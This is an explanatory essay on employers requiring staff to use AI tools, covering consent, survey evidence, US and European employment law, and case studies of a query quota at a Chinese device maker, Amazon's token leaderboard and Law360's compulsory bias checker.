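# Employer mandates to use AI tools and the problem of meaningful consent

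## What employers require and what employees are asked to agree to

An AI mandate is an employer's requirement that staff use artificial intelligence tools in their work. Some employers make this a written rule, while others enforce it through performance reviews. Most mandates concern generative AI, software that produces text, code or images, which spread through offices after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Employers have always chosen the tools of the job, and few people thought a typist had to consent to a word processor. Consent is a harder question with generative AI because the software may record the person using it and sometimes produces false information that somebody has to answer for.

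Shopify, a Canadian company that makes software for online shops, was an early example. Its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, has called AI use a baseline expectation (Osmonbekov, *As bosses push workers to use AI*, 2026). In an April 2025 memo, he told staff that AI use would count in performance reviews and that teams wanting more people must first show why AI could not do the work. He wrote that staff were welcome to try opting out, but that he doubted it would go well for them.

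### Degrees of compulsion

Mandates differ mainly in what happens to employees who ignore them. At the mild end, employers only encourage AI use. Amazon, for example, urged its software engineers to adopt AI when it was useful, according to Osmonbekov. Encouragement can still put pressure on employees. Suggestions from colleagues and managers led one administrator at the University of Kentucky to ask for an exemption, even though the university had no AI directive.

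A stated expectation such as Shopify's goes further, because employees who don't use AI know they are falling short, even if nobody has specified a penalty. When managers count AI use in appraisals, the penalty is a lower rating, which perhaps brings a smaller pay rise or a missed promotion. *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (Cawley, 2026) reported in December that bosses now describe AI as an appraisal issue.

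A usage quota sets a minimum amount of AI use, measured in queries, log-ins or tokens (the units of text, each roughly a short word or part of one, by which AI use is billed). Some workplaces require a set number of tokens or amount of logged time, according to Washington Post reporting excerpted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026); others hold compulsory training sessions, which need not oblige anyone to use the tools afterwards. A quota requires monitoring, which creates a record of the employee's behaviour. It also measures consumption, which is a poor proxy for useful work. "You can consume a lot of tokens without creating a lot of value," the Stanford management scholar Arvind Karunakaran told the Post.

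An employer can also build the tool into the workflow so that no work passes without it. The legal news service Law360 did something close to this when it made an AI checker compulsory for its journalists. Employers hardly need a penalty to enforce such a mandate, because it is hard to evade. A programmer with a token quota can run pointless queries and then write the code by hand, but a reporter whose article must go through the checker has no comparable workaround.

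The scale is only a rough guide to how much pressure employees feel. A mild "expectation" at a company that is cutting jobs may put more pressure on them than a trivial quota at a secure one. Pressure also changes what people tell their managers. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) describes employees who use AI even when it slows them down and who lie about how much it has helped. An employer that takes high usage as a sign of enthusiasm may be seeing the effect of its own mandate.

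### How many workers use AI, how many must, and how much say they have

The most regular measurement of AI use at work in the US is Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a tracker that draws on a panel Gallup recruits by random sampling. In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. The share using it at least a few times a week had grown quickly from 28% in February, when Gallup (2026) surveyed 23,717 employees.

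Official statistics agree fairly well after allowing for differences in wording. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reported that, as of March, about 55% of workers had ever used AI on the job for at least one of 11 listed tasks. Of those, 70% had used it on at least one day in the previous week, or roughly 38% of all workers. That is higher than Gallup's weekly figure, but the Census Bureau included people who had used AI on only one day, and its examples of AI included voice recognition and machine learning generally.

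*Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports lower AI use in a study that Gallup ran with the nonprofit Jobs for the Future and The Families & Workers Fund. In that study, 28% of employees used AI at least weekly and 54% had not used it at work at all. The gap between estimates may be partly due to differences in who was surveyed. Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026) describes a sample of more than 17,000 that includes part-time workers and people outside ordinary payroll employment, whom national labour surveys often leave out.

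Use varies widely around these averages. In August, daily use was 44% in the technology sector and between 8% and 17% in seven of the ten industries that Gallup tracks. *AI at Work* (2026), an Ipsos poll for the progressive policy group Groundwork Collaborative, found that 54% of white-collar workers used AI at least monthly, compared with 21% of blue-collar workers. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026), which used Gallup's panel data, found that the percentage of frequent users was in the low 40s among senior leaders and in the low 20s among employees who manage nobody. The people who can issue mandates therefore use the tools more, on average, than the employees below them, and may misjudge how those employees will react to being told to use them.

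The number of workers required to use AI is much less certain. Gallup's tracker covers how often employees use AI, whether their manager supports it and whether the organisation has a plan for it, none of which measures compulsion. The nearest figure comes from the American Psychological Association (APA), whose Dennis Stolle told the National Academies that about one in five workers in its spring 2025 survey felt pressured by their employer to use AI. That figure could overstate or understate how many are required to, since some people feel pressure where no rule exists and others follow a rule without minding it. Pressure can also come from sources other than the employer. In the APA's 2026 survey, which Osmonbekov cited, 37% worried about falling behind colleagues if they did not use AI, and 48% feared that it could make some or all of their duties obsolete.

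More than half of employees have less influence over the adoption of new technology than they would like, according to the Post's report on the 2026 Gallup and Jobs for the Future study. The first edition, a year earlier, put the share wanting more influence at 55%, and Tech Brew's *Workers who have less say in AI adoption report lower job satisfaction* (2025) noted that it varied little with education. These findings show that the wish for more influence is common and not confined to technical staff. In Gallup's *Employees With Influence on Tech Adoption Are More Satisfied*, 58% of employees with a lot of influence over technology reported high job satisfaction, against 24% of those with none. Senior people tend to have both influence and better jobs, so this comparison cannot establish that having a say in technology makes people happier.

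Many employees also lack basic information. In August 2026, only 26% told Gallup that their organisation had communicated a clear plan for integrating AI, although 49% said it had begun to integrate it. Makridis found that employees who perceived a clear strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI frequently, and that frequent use without one was associated with more burnout. These are correlations, and well-run firms probably do better at strategy and much else, but they suggest that telling employees to use AI without explaining what it is for harms them.

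### Why surveys by vendors are weak evidence

Other surveys report far more dramatic numbers, some that most firms now require AI and others that most staff refuse it. Many of these surveys come from companies that sell AI or services to help customers adopt it. Both results are good for their business, because hesitant executives hear that competitors already use AI, and executives who have already bought the software hear that their staff need help.

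The claim that 80% of white-collar workers refuse AI mandates rests on a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries, according to *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The survey was conducted by WalkMe, a subsidiary of the software company SAP whose products guide staff through other software. It found that 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the past 30 days and done the work by hand, and a further 33% had not used AI at all. Adding the two gives 87%, or "roughly eight in 10". But the first group would include anyone who uses AI every day and skipped it once, and WalkMe's own report says the non-users are not resisting but have not been trained or reached. The survey answers do not show whether workers in either group were under a mandate.

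Among employees who have AI tools available but don't use them, 46% prefer to keep working as they do now, according to polling that Fortune (2026) reported. About four in ten cited ethical opposition, concern about data privacy or doubt that AI could help with their work. Ethical objectors are therefore only some of the non-users and a smaller share of the workforce.

Employer surveys have a different weakness. They often question executives, who can truthfully report a policy that half the staff have never heard of. In WalkMe's data, for example, 88% of executives thought employees had adequate tools, but only 21% of workers agreed. Employer surveys may also count firms, so that a company of twenty weighs as much as one of twenty thousand.

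Surveys independent of the industry also have limits. For *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now*, the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon (2026) commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 1,250 US workers. He warned that people who choose to join an online panel may answer differently from workers picked at random, a kind of warning that few vendors attach to their headline findings.

### Four things an employee may be agreeing to

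When staff start using an AI tool that their employer has announced, it is easier to say that they have agreed than to say what they have agreed to. For example, a hospital might tell its doctors to use an AI scribe, which is software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note.

The doctor first agrees to a change in method. Software will draft the notes that the doctor used to write, and the doctor will correct them. This may be welcome or tiresome, and over years it may weaken a skill, but employers have always made similar changes.

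The doctor also agrees to be recorded. The scribe captures the doctor's voice along with the patient's, and the hospital may be able to see how long each consultation lasted or how heavily the doctor edited the draft. When an office worker has to meet a quota for AI use, their prompts and log-ins also become data about them. Someone could be happy to use AI and still object to being monitored in these ways.

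Employees are also asked to answer for the AI's output. A doctor who signs a note written by an AI scribe is responsible for it, even if the scribe has added a symptom the patient never mentioned. AI systems can invent content and present it as fact, which makes this responsibility heavier than it was with older tools, because a fluent invention is harder to spot than a typing error. An employer that demands both faster work and careful checking may be asking for more than the working hours allow.

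Under vicarious liability, an old legal rule, an employer must pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. A patient harmed by a doctor's careless note, for example, can generally claim against the hospital that employs the doctor. The rule gives the injured person someone to sue who has money, but the employee may still face a claim, dismissal or the loss of a professional licence. Contracts and insurance often determine who finally pays.

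Finally, using the tool exposes the patient, whose words go to a software supplier and whose treatment may depend on the draft. A lawyer who pastes a client's papers into a chatbot exposes the client in a similar way. Employees can agree to take part in this exposure, but only the patient or client can waive their own rights, so a hospital does not obtain patients' consent by getting its doctors to agree.

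### What makes consent valid

Consent is agreement that makes an act permissible when it would otherwise wrong someone or breach a right. Without it, a surgeon's incision would be an assault. Law and ethics therefore usually attach conditions to consent. The person must have the relevant information, which for an AI tool would include what it records, who sees the record and who is responsible for mistakes. They must also be able to understand and weigh the decision, a capacity that nearly all working adults have but some patients lack. Finally, the agreement must be voluntary, which means it cannot result from coercion or the lack of any acceptable alternative.

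AI mandates can make it hard for employees to agree voluntarily, and the practical test of voluntariness is whether they have a real option to refuse. An opt-out form does not give them that option if everybody knows that those who sign it will be the first to lose their jobs in the next round of cuts. A somewhat slower manual process probably does, if anyone can use it without getting a mark on their record. Most workplaces fall between these two cases, and philosophers disagree about whether a threat of dismissal makes agreement involuntary when the employer had the right to dismiss the employee.

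### The legal default

Employment law generally does not require employers to get staff's consent before introducing a new tool. The default in the United States is at-will employment, under which an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid, or for no reason, and the worker may leave just as freely. Montana is the only state that departs from this default, requiring good cause for dismissal after a probationary period, though individual contracts, union agreements and civil-service rules protect many workers in other states. An employer can therefore tell at-will staff to start using AI within days and dismiss anyone who refuses. Most courts treat staff who keep working as having accepted the change.

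Other countries generally make dismissal harder, but employers there start from a similar position because employees must follow lawful and reasonable instructions. In Germany the employer may decide the content, place and time of work at its fair discretion, within the limits of the contract. English judges treat the duty to obey such instructions as an unwritten term of every employment contract, and they have applied it to new technology. In *Cresswell v Board of Inland Revenue* (1984), tax staff who had worked with paper records refused to operate a computer system, arguing that its introduction broke their contracts. The High Court ruled against them. It held that they would be doing recognisably the same job in a different way, and that employees must adapt to new methods if the employer trains them. The Revenue could withhold their pay until they did so.

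The reasoning applies easily to AI, but it assumes that the job stays the same. A translator who used to translate and now corrects machine drafts all day has a stronger argument than the tax staff had that the employer has substituted different work, which would require fresh agreement. *Cresswell* was also a dispute about working methods, and the court did not decide whether an employer may record its staff through the tool or blame them for the tool's errors.

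An employer therefore usually needs no consent to change how work is done, but there are exceptions. A collective agreement, a binding contract between an employer and a union, can restrict what management may require, as it has for journalists and screenwriters. In France and Germany, the employer may have to inform, consult or reach agreement with a works council, an elected body of employees, before introducing a system. European data protection law requires a legal basis for any processing of personal data, so the recording needs its own justification even where the instruction to use the tool is lawful. Lawyers and clinicians owe duties to courts, clients and patients that an employer cannot override. In all these cases, the power to check the employer lies largely with someone other than the employee who dislikes the tool. US law on religious accommodation is different because one employee's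 sincere religious belief can oblige the employer to adjust the rule for that person, unless doing so would impose an undue hardship on the business.

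## Compulsory use measured: a query quota, a three-week trial and Amazon's leaderboard

Most employers can make staff use AI without asking for their consent, so the practical check on a mandate is usually whether it works. Two companies in China gave researchers detailed records of what happened when they made use compulsory. One required several thousand office staff to send an AI assistant a set number of queries every month, which filled its logs with repeated and irrelevant questions. The other made some salespeople use an AI tool for three weeks and then let them choose again, and they used it more after the three weeks than they had before.

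### A quota of 200 queries a month

The first company makes cardiovascular devices and employs about 9,000 people. Gong, Li and Pu (2026) give it the pseudonym MedTech Corp in *The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption*. On 1 March 2025 it opened an AI assistant to everyone outside production. The assistant ran on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, adapted to the firm's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. With it, a salesperson could prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes, compared with 40 to 60 minutes of searching by hand. But by the end of the month only 14.8% of eligible staff had sent it a query.

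On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered all of these employees, about 5,000 people, to send at least 200 queries a month. Anyone who sent fewer than 180 would get a formal warning the first time and a fine of 200 yuan, a little under $30, for repeatedly falling short. The fine was about 2% of average monthly pay, according to *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a fuller study of the same firm that appeared in September.

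The order got people to try the assistant. By the end of April 46% of staff had used it, and by the end of June 59.1% had. Some of that growth might have happened anyway, because the tool was only a month old when the quota began. The quota started in every branch at once, so there was no comparison group. After three months of compulsory use, about four in ten staff had not sent any queries. Either managers did not enforce the quota on everyone, or many people chose to risk the fine rather than send 200 queries.

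Employees who used the assistant aimed for the target. An active employee's monthly total was exactly 200 queries in 12% of cases and above 220 in only 5%, a pattern that genuine work is unlikely to produce. Staff also put off queries until the end of the month, sending about 3% of the month's total on each working day in the first half and 7% to 8% on each of the last few days.

Under the 200-query quota, 31% of queries were repeated or off-task. Typical off-task queries asked for a groom's wedding speech or a logic puzzle for a ten-year-old, or asked whether an air fryer destroys the omega-3 in fish. The researchers had the full text of every query, and counted one as a repeat only if it matched, word for word, an earlier query from the same employee in the same month. A language model sorted queries by how closely they related to the employee's job, and its labels agreed well with those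 of three human judges on a sample of 1,000.

The true amount of padding could be higher or lower than 31%. Padding would not be counted if someone reworded the same question, or asked a plausible work question and ignored the answer. Some queries that were counted as padding, such as the request for a wedding speech, may have met a real need.

The examples also include an employee regretting lost friendships and past mistakes. A quota gives people a reason to type whatever comes to mind into a system their employer logs in full. The law on keeping such logs varies by country.

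### What changed when the firm halved the quota

Employees complained that producing 200 queries took too long, and in July headquarters lowered the target to 100 without having looked at what the queries contained. It announced the change in a memo rather than a formal notice, and some branches took the memo as guidance and waited for further instructions. Of the 42 branches in the September study, 19 switched immediately, eight switched over the next five months, and 15 were still enforcing the old target in December. The assistant's screen showed a running count but no target, so staff in those 15 branches could not learn from it that headquarters had halved the requirement. Many kept sending about 200 queries a month.

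This muddle gave Gong and colleagues a natural experiment. In any month, they could compare how much employees' behaviour had changed in branches that had switched and in branches that had not. The comparison is fair only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the switch. That assumption is reasonable because the groups had similar staff and similar AI use beforehand, and their trends were parallel until the switch.

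| | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly totals of active staff exactly on target | 12% | 11% |
| Monthly totals of active staff more than 10% above target | 5% | 25% |
| Queries that were repeated or off-task | 31% | 18% |

Staff aimed for the new quota as precisely as they had for the old one. But a quarter of the monthly totals were now well above it, perhaps because some staff had found their own uses for AI, though a few were probably still working to the old quota out of habit.

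A comparison of the branches shows that the lower target cut the average employee's use by about 29 queries a month, 26 of which were repeated or off-task. Work-related queries fell by fewer than three, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The margin of error for that change runs from a loss of 14 to a gain of seven, so the firm may have lost some useful queries too. The most specific queries, about a particular product and a particular customer or problem, rose by 11.5 a month.

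The quota led even willing users to waste time padding their totals. When the target fell, employees who had tried the assistant before it was compulsory cut their repeated and off-task queries by about 38 a month, compared with about 23 for everyone else.

### Queries and sales

MedTech had individual performance figures only for its sales staff. In the January case study, Gong and colleagues reported that salespeople with high query totals tended to sell less, while those with more work-relevant queries tended to sell more. In the September analysis, the link between total queries and sales was too weak to distinguish from zero. But an extra 100 repeated or off-task queries in a month was associated with about 2.5% lower sales, and an extra 100 work-related queries with about 1.8% higher sales. A manager who sees only the total cannot tell which kind of query an employee is making.

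These correlations don't show which way the influence runs. Padding may take time away from customers, and useful queries may help to win them. But a salesperson with many hospital visits also has more to ask the assistant about, and one who is having a bad month may fall behind on everything, including the quota, and then rush to meet it with repeated queries. Gong and colleagues compared each person with themselves over time, which rules out the explanation that better salespeople simply write better queries, but good months could still lead people to write better queries.

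The halving of the quota is better evidence because local human resources teams, not salespeople, decided when it took effect. Sales rose by about 7% under the lower quota. That estimate is based on just over 500 people in eight branches, and its margin of error puts the rise between 1% and 14%.

A 7% rise is surprisingly large, given that the lower target removed only about 28 useless queries per salesperson per month. Based on the correlations, removing that many would raise sales by less than 1%, and at two minutes each they would have taken about an hour. The rush at the end of the month may have disrupted sales work by more than that hour, or staff may have put the assistant to better use once the pressure eased. The real effect could also lie near the bottom of the range. The data cannot separate these explanations, so it is safer to conclude that the higher target hurt sales than to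 rely on the 7% figure. The study also cannot show what would have happened without a quota, since every branch had one.

### Three weeks without a choice

The second company sells online lessons. Its salespeople book trial classes for prospective pupils, and the company had given them an algorithm that could match each pupil with a teacher. The algorithm was not generative AI, and the experiment took place in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released. Salespeople used the algorithm for about 21% of their bookings, mostly for pupils who seemed unlikely to sign up.

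That selective use made the algorithm look worse than it was, according to Xinyu Cao, Chenshan Hu, Jiankun Sun and Dennis Zhang in *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*. A salesperson who gives it only weak prospects will see few of them buy, and may blame the algorithm. While use was voluntary, staff did not seem to learn from results, since the success of a salesperson's recent algorithmic bookings had no detectable effect on how often they used the algorithm afterwards.

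*Appendices for “How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption”*, by Cao, Hu and colleagues, describes a three-week trial in which the company divided 171 salespeople into three groups. It required 59 of them to use the algorithm for every booking, barred 53 from using it, and let 59 choose as before. The software enforced the requirement by removing the list of available teachers from the screen and leaving only a button that let the algorithm choose, so nobody in the required group could make a booking while only pretending to use the algorithm.

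In the month after the trial, when everyone could choose again, the required group's use was 15.8 percentage points higher than expected from the free group's behaviour. That is a rise of about three quarters from a starting point of 21%. Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI*, written by Sun, gives the figure as "almost 16%", which could be misread as a rise from 21% to about 24%.

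People might have kept using the algorithm because they had learned that it worked, or simply because they had got used to it. To tell these apart, the researchers modelled a salesperson who decides what share of bookings, *a*, to hand to the algorithm by maximising

expected reward(*a*) − effort(*a*) − habit cost(|*a* − *a₀*|).

Here *a₀* is the share they handed over in the previous period. The habit cost grows as they move away from *a₀*, and the expected reward depends on how good they think the algorithm is. Everyone in the required group finished the trial handing over 100%, so they all had the same *a₀*. If only habit mattered, they should all have reduced that share in much the same way. If they were also learning, those who had seen better results should have continued to hand over more.

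The second prediction fits the data better. In the required group, employees whose conversion rate improved more during the three-week trial used the algorithm more afterwards, but the free group showed no such pattern. The conversion rate is the share of trial classes that led to a purchase within 17 days. The required group also began to trust the algorithm with promising pupils, which habit would not obviously explain. In CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?*, Cao makes the same argument against habit.

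It is less clear how much of what each person learned rested on good evidence. Forced use did not significantly change conversion rates, so the correct conclusion was that salespeople sold about as many lessons with the algorithm as when choosing by hand, with less effort. But the average salesperson in the required group made only about 70 bookings in three weeks. With so few, luck must account for much of the difference between people's results, and anyone with a lucky run would have credited the algorithm. The link also weakened, to the edge of statistical significance, when Cao and colleagues compared results during the trial only with each person's earlier algorithmic bookings.

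Compulsion does not seem to have made more people leave. About 81% of the required group stayed, compared with 80% of the free group. Turnover at the company was high, and 30 of the 171 people left during the three weeks. A modest effect on resignations would be hard to detect in groups this small.

The Imperial headline goes further than the experiment supports. The algorithm made one narrow choice, and the salesperson found out within 17 days whether a sale had followed. A lawyer who uses generative AI to draft a contract may not find out for years whether a clause was wrong, and someone else may find the mistake. After three weeks of compulsory drafting, that lawyer could know how convenient the software is but not how reliable it is. Cao is more cautious than the headline and warns that resistance may grow if employees feel pressure without understanding the reason for it. The team had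 originally set out to test the tool fairly, and the lasting rise in use surprised her too.

### Amazon's leaderboard and its later guidance

Amazon's experience suggests that staff will inflate their AI use even without a fine. In May 2026 the company set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, then ranked them by how many tokens they used, according to Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026). The ranking, called Kirorank, drew on activity in Kiro, Amazon's AI platform for developers. Some employees raised their rank by giving pointless work to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. This became known as "tokenmaxxing", and Amazon had to pay for the computing.

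By that account, Amazon closed the leaderboard within the month, although *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) dates the ranking to June. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked employees to stop using AI for its own sake. Accounts also differ on whose leaderboard it was. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) calls it unofficial, and Amazon said it was a test version of a dashboard it had never formally approved. If so, people were gaming a ranking that carried no official reward. They may have enjoyed the competition, or suspected that their managers were looking at it anyway.

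In October Amazon published revised guidance for its software engineers. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) introduced it with the principle that results matter most, whichever tools an engineer uses. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reported that the emphasis had shifted from how much engineers use AI to results for customers. The accompanying memo described usage metrics such as token counts as "deeply flawed" and warned that turning them into targets could raise costs. Amazon says an engineer whose work does not benefit from AI should treat this as "a finding, not a failing", document the reasons and take them to a manager.

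That comes close to a right to refuse, and it is more than MedTech's staff had. But Amazon kept the metrics. Its leaders wrote that AI use has correlated well with the results that matter, and that teams and individuals who are not adopting it are falling behind. They told managers to find out why the lightest users use AI so little and to check that the heaviest users are delivering more. Tilo noted that the memo does not say whether the figures count in formal reviews or promotions. According to Osmonbekov, it does tell engineers that it is appropriate to consider the figures "as you think about your career". A cautious engineer would probably read that as advice to keep their numbers up.

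Amazon's claim about correlation has the same weakness as MedTech's sales figures. Teams whose work suits AI will use it more and may also benefit more from it, so a manager can infer little about a team whose work does not suit it. Amazon has also relied on counts of code changes and reviews, which AI can increase without improving the product. Another measure it has adopted, "normalised deployments", tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. This should be harder to inflate than a token count, although somebody still has to decide what is useful.

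Other employers have turned against token counts, mainly because of the cost. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) reported in July that workplaces' bills were rising without a similar rise in productivity. In China, a technology worker told Liu (*China’s Big Tech Turns Cautious on Staff Tokens*, 2026) that a department of around 20 people had spent about 50,000 yuan ($7,380) on tokens in one month and achieved nothing. Tencent, the internet company, has ruled out a leaderboard and allocates tokens based on what each job needs.

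At another Chinese company, heavy AI use once counted in an employee's favour. Now his supervisor comes to discuss his usage and output when he has used half of his monthly allowance. Employees like him are no longer pressed to use more AI, but the monitoring that came with that pressure continues.

### What happens over a longer period

A loss of interest in the job is harder to see in a log than padding. Stanford HAI's *Want Employees to Embrace AI?* describes how Arvind Karunakaran, Roshni Raveendhran and Tami Kim looked for it by interviewing 184 employees at a law firm, an advertising agency and an IT services company, all of which had adopted generative AI. Employees who had to use AI said that their work had lost its meaning, and this made them less keen to learn. One was reluctant to pick up new skills because "whatever I learn today will be outdated by next month".

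The researchers also spent nearly two years observing two divisions of the law firm that were nearly identical in size, field of law, pay and promotion. Both had the same AI tool for drafting contracts and non-disclosure agreements. In one division, the manager presented the tool to paralegals as a way to produce documents faster. They used it only for tasks they already did, and described feeling like cogs in a machine. In the other, the manager asked paralegals which tasks bored them and what they had always wanted to do but never had time for. These paralegals used the tool 58% more and experimented with it 70% more. They took up legal research and case analysis, and lobbied to attend strategy meetings with the lawyers.

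In the Washington Post report that Slashdot excerpted, Karunakaran concludes more broadly that mandates may raise productivity in the short term, but that over the medium to long term employees tend to feel devalued, disengage and find ways to meet the requirement without thinking. The interviews support the claim that employees feel devalued. They are much weaker evidence on productivity, because people's accounts of their own work cannot show whether output rose and then fell.

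The comparison between the two divisions tests how managers introduced the tool and what help they gave, not the effect of mandates. Paralegals in the second division also had formal training, weekly lunches to share tips, mentoring and time set aside to explore. With only two divisions, it is impossible to tell how much of the 58% came from the manager's pitch, how much from the time to explore, and how much from having a better manager.

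Karunakaran could still be right about the later disengagement, and the other studies could easily have missed it. Cao and colleagues followed their salespeople for only one month after the trial. Gong and colleagues tracked MedTech's staff from March to December, but they compared a high quota with a lower one and did not ask staff how they felt about the work. None of the three teams compared employees required to use AI with employees free to choose over a full year.

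### When compulsory use informs a later choice

The salespeople could hardly fake their use of the algorithm, because the company measured it on bookings they had to make anyway. MedTech's staff could meet their quota without doing any work, which explains much of the padding. But preventing fake use does not turn a mandate into a trial. An employer can build AI permanently into the workflow, as Law360 did with its checker, and never learn whether staff would have chosen it.

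After the education company let its salespeople choose again whether to use the algorithm, what they did in the following month was evidence of what they thought of it. MedTech's quota had no end date, and a count of 200 queries didn't distinguish an enthusiast from someone who thought the assistant was useless. Managers could have learned a little from the employees who went well past the target, but most employees stopped once they reached it.

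The trial could also have shown that the tool did worse. The company kept a group that could book as before, so it would have noticed if far fewer lessons had sold with the algorithm, and each salesperson could see their own results. MedTech's headquarters set its quota without a comparison group and changed it without reading the queries. Amazon's invitation to report where AI does not help is better, as long as engineers can do so without harming their careers.

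The salespeople did not necessarily consent to the three weeks, and whether their later approval could justify the compulsion is a separate question. But an employer that wants to find out whether generative AI helps could copy much of the design. It would require employees to use the tool on real work for a fixed period, exempt a similar group, and check quality as well as speed for long enough to catch mistakes that surface late. It would then have to let people stop and leave AI use out of their appraisals, because if use still affects their ratings, they will keep using the tool whatever they learned from the trial.

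## Newsrooms: Law360's compulsory AI checker and the Politico arbitration

When Law360 made its AI checker compulsory, its journalists could respond together because a union represents more than 200 of the 350 people in the newsroom. They petitioned management to make the tool voluntary again. Journalists at Politico had a stronger means of objecting because their union contract contained rules on AI. An arbitrator found that the company had broken those rules.

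### How Law360's checker became compulsory

Law360 belongs to the legal information company LexisNexis and sends daily newsletters to more than 2.8 million subscribers. At the end of 2024, its newsroom began testing AI tools that LexisNexis had built. One of them, later called the bias indicator, checks drafts for bias and flags sentences to be made more impartial. Andrew Deck reported what happened next for Nieman Lab, a website about journalism, and Practice Source's *Law360 mandates reporters use AI “bias” detection on all stories* reproduces much of his account.

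Reporters could ignore the indicator until 15 May 2025, when the editor-in-chief, Anne Urda, emailed the union to say that AI tools were now mandatory for all stories. The compulsory uses she named included giving copy a neutral voice, drafting headlines, tagging stories, and refining and editing articles.

Management said little about why it imposed the mandate. Urda told staff the next day that leaders were exploring how to increase use of the tools, which explains the mandate only if more use is good in itself. A meeting in April suggests another motive. Teresa Harmon, the LexisNexis vice-president in charge of legal news, accused the newsroom of liberal bias in its coverage of the Trump administration, citing unspecified reader complaints. She criticised the headline "DOGE officials arrive at SEC with unclear agenda", about a visit by the administration's cost-cutting team to the securities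 regulator. Two employees who attended said she had suggested the bias indicator as a possible solution. According to Roush (2025), in *Law360 stories now must go through AI-powered “bias” tool*, Urda told several staff that the decision came from above her, but Deck could not establish whether Harmon was directly involved.

Some of the indicator's suggestions would have made stories less informative. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that President Trump had illegally sent the National Guard to protests in Los Angeles. Law360's article noted that in 60 years no president had mobilised a state's Guard without a request from its governor. The indicator flagged the sentence because it might "subtly critique the administration". It also flagged a line that said the judge had "pushed back" against the government and suggested "disagreed" instead, although the judge's opinion had called the deployment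 the act of "a monarchist".

The tool often failed to distinguish a reporter's own words from a quotation. It flagged a sentence in which experts said that a Supreme Court ruling had come at a key time for employment law, because this "may suggest a perspective". In a story about an anaesthetist's discrimination lawsuit, it advised against mentioning the suit's wider implications, although explaining them is much of what a legal news service offers.

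Deck reviewed nearly a dozen examples, and staff told him they were typical. People who resent a tool tend to remember its worst suggestions, so the examples don't establish how often it was wrong. A true sentence can still be slanted, so an editor might sometimes welcome the warning. But confusing a source's opinion with the reporter's is a basic mistake for a bias checker, and a user who sees it often will probably stop taking the warnings seriously.

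Reporters rejected the edits in most cases. Law360 required them to consult the tool but not to accept its suggestions, so they still controlled the words published under their names. But Urda told union members that management could monitor each employee's usage and had reserved the right to discipline people. Staff did not know whether the reporter or the editor was supposed to run the check, or what would happen to someone who refused. An executive had accused the newsroom of bias only weeks earlier, so a reporter who kept dismissing the warnings might reasonably have worried about how that would look.

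On 17 June Hailey Konnath, the union's chair at Law360, sent management a petition, signed by over 90% of the union, calling for the tool to become "completely voluntary". It said journalists should choose their own tools and be "not pressured to use unproven technology against our will". Some may have signed out of loyalty to colleagues, but with so much opposition Law360 could not treat compliance as agreement. New York's federation of local unions, NYC CLC, then asked the public to support the campaign in *Tell Law360 That You Want To Read News Produced By Humans*, and said the checker also flagged court filings as biased. Public accounts of the dispute largely stop in July 2025, when the mandate was still in force, so it is unclear whether Law360 still requires the checks.

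### When US law makes an employer bargain first

Employers can ignore a petition, but US law sometimes requires them to negotiate. Under the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, a private employer whose staff have chosen a union must bargain with it in good faith over wages, hours and other terms and conditions of employment. In *NLRB v. Katz* (1962), the Supreme Court held that an employer violates this duty if it changes one of these terms without bargaining first. The employer generally has to notify the union, consider its proposals and wait until the two sides either agree or reach an impasse, when further talks would be useless. At an impasse, the employer may impose its last offer. Neither side has to concede anything, so the union can delay a change and argue against it but cannot veto it.

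Many new tools fall outside this duty. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the Act, requires bargaining only over changes that are material, substantial and significant, and a better spellchecker is unlikely to qualify. Employers can also make some decisions about the basic direction of the business, such as closing part of it, without bargaining over them, but they usually still have to bargain over the effects on staff.

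An employer is more likely to have to bargain over a compulsory AI tool if it monitors employees' use of the tool or punishes them for not using it. The Board has generally treated rules backed by discipline as working conditions. In *Colgate-Palmolive* (1997), it held that a company had to bargain over hidden cameras in the workplace. Law360's monitoring and threat of discipline would therefore be easier to challenge than its choice of software.

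A publisher could reply that bias is an editorial matter in which the union has no say. In *Peerless Publications* (1987), a case about a newspaper's ethics code, the Board agreed that protecting editorial integrity is at the core of a publisher's control, but it would exempt from bargaining only rules drawn narrowly for that purpose. Law360's mandate also covered headlines and story tags, and Urda had presented it as a way to increase usage, so it would be hard to defend as a narrow rule about integrity.

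A union can also give up its right to bargain. Many contracts contain a management-rights clause, which lists decisions the employer may make alone, often including working methods and new technology. The dispute is then over how specific the clause must be. For most of its history the Board has required a "clear and unmistakable" waiver. In 2019 it began asking only whether the contract covered the subject, and in December 2024 it returned to the stricter test. The federal appeals court in Washington has long preferred the looser one. A clause that lets management decide working methods and does not mention AI or monitoring might permit a mandate like Law360's under the looser test but not under the stricter one.

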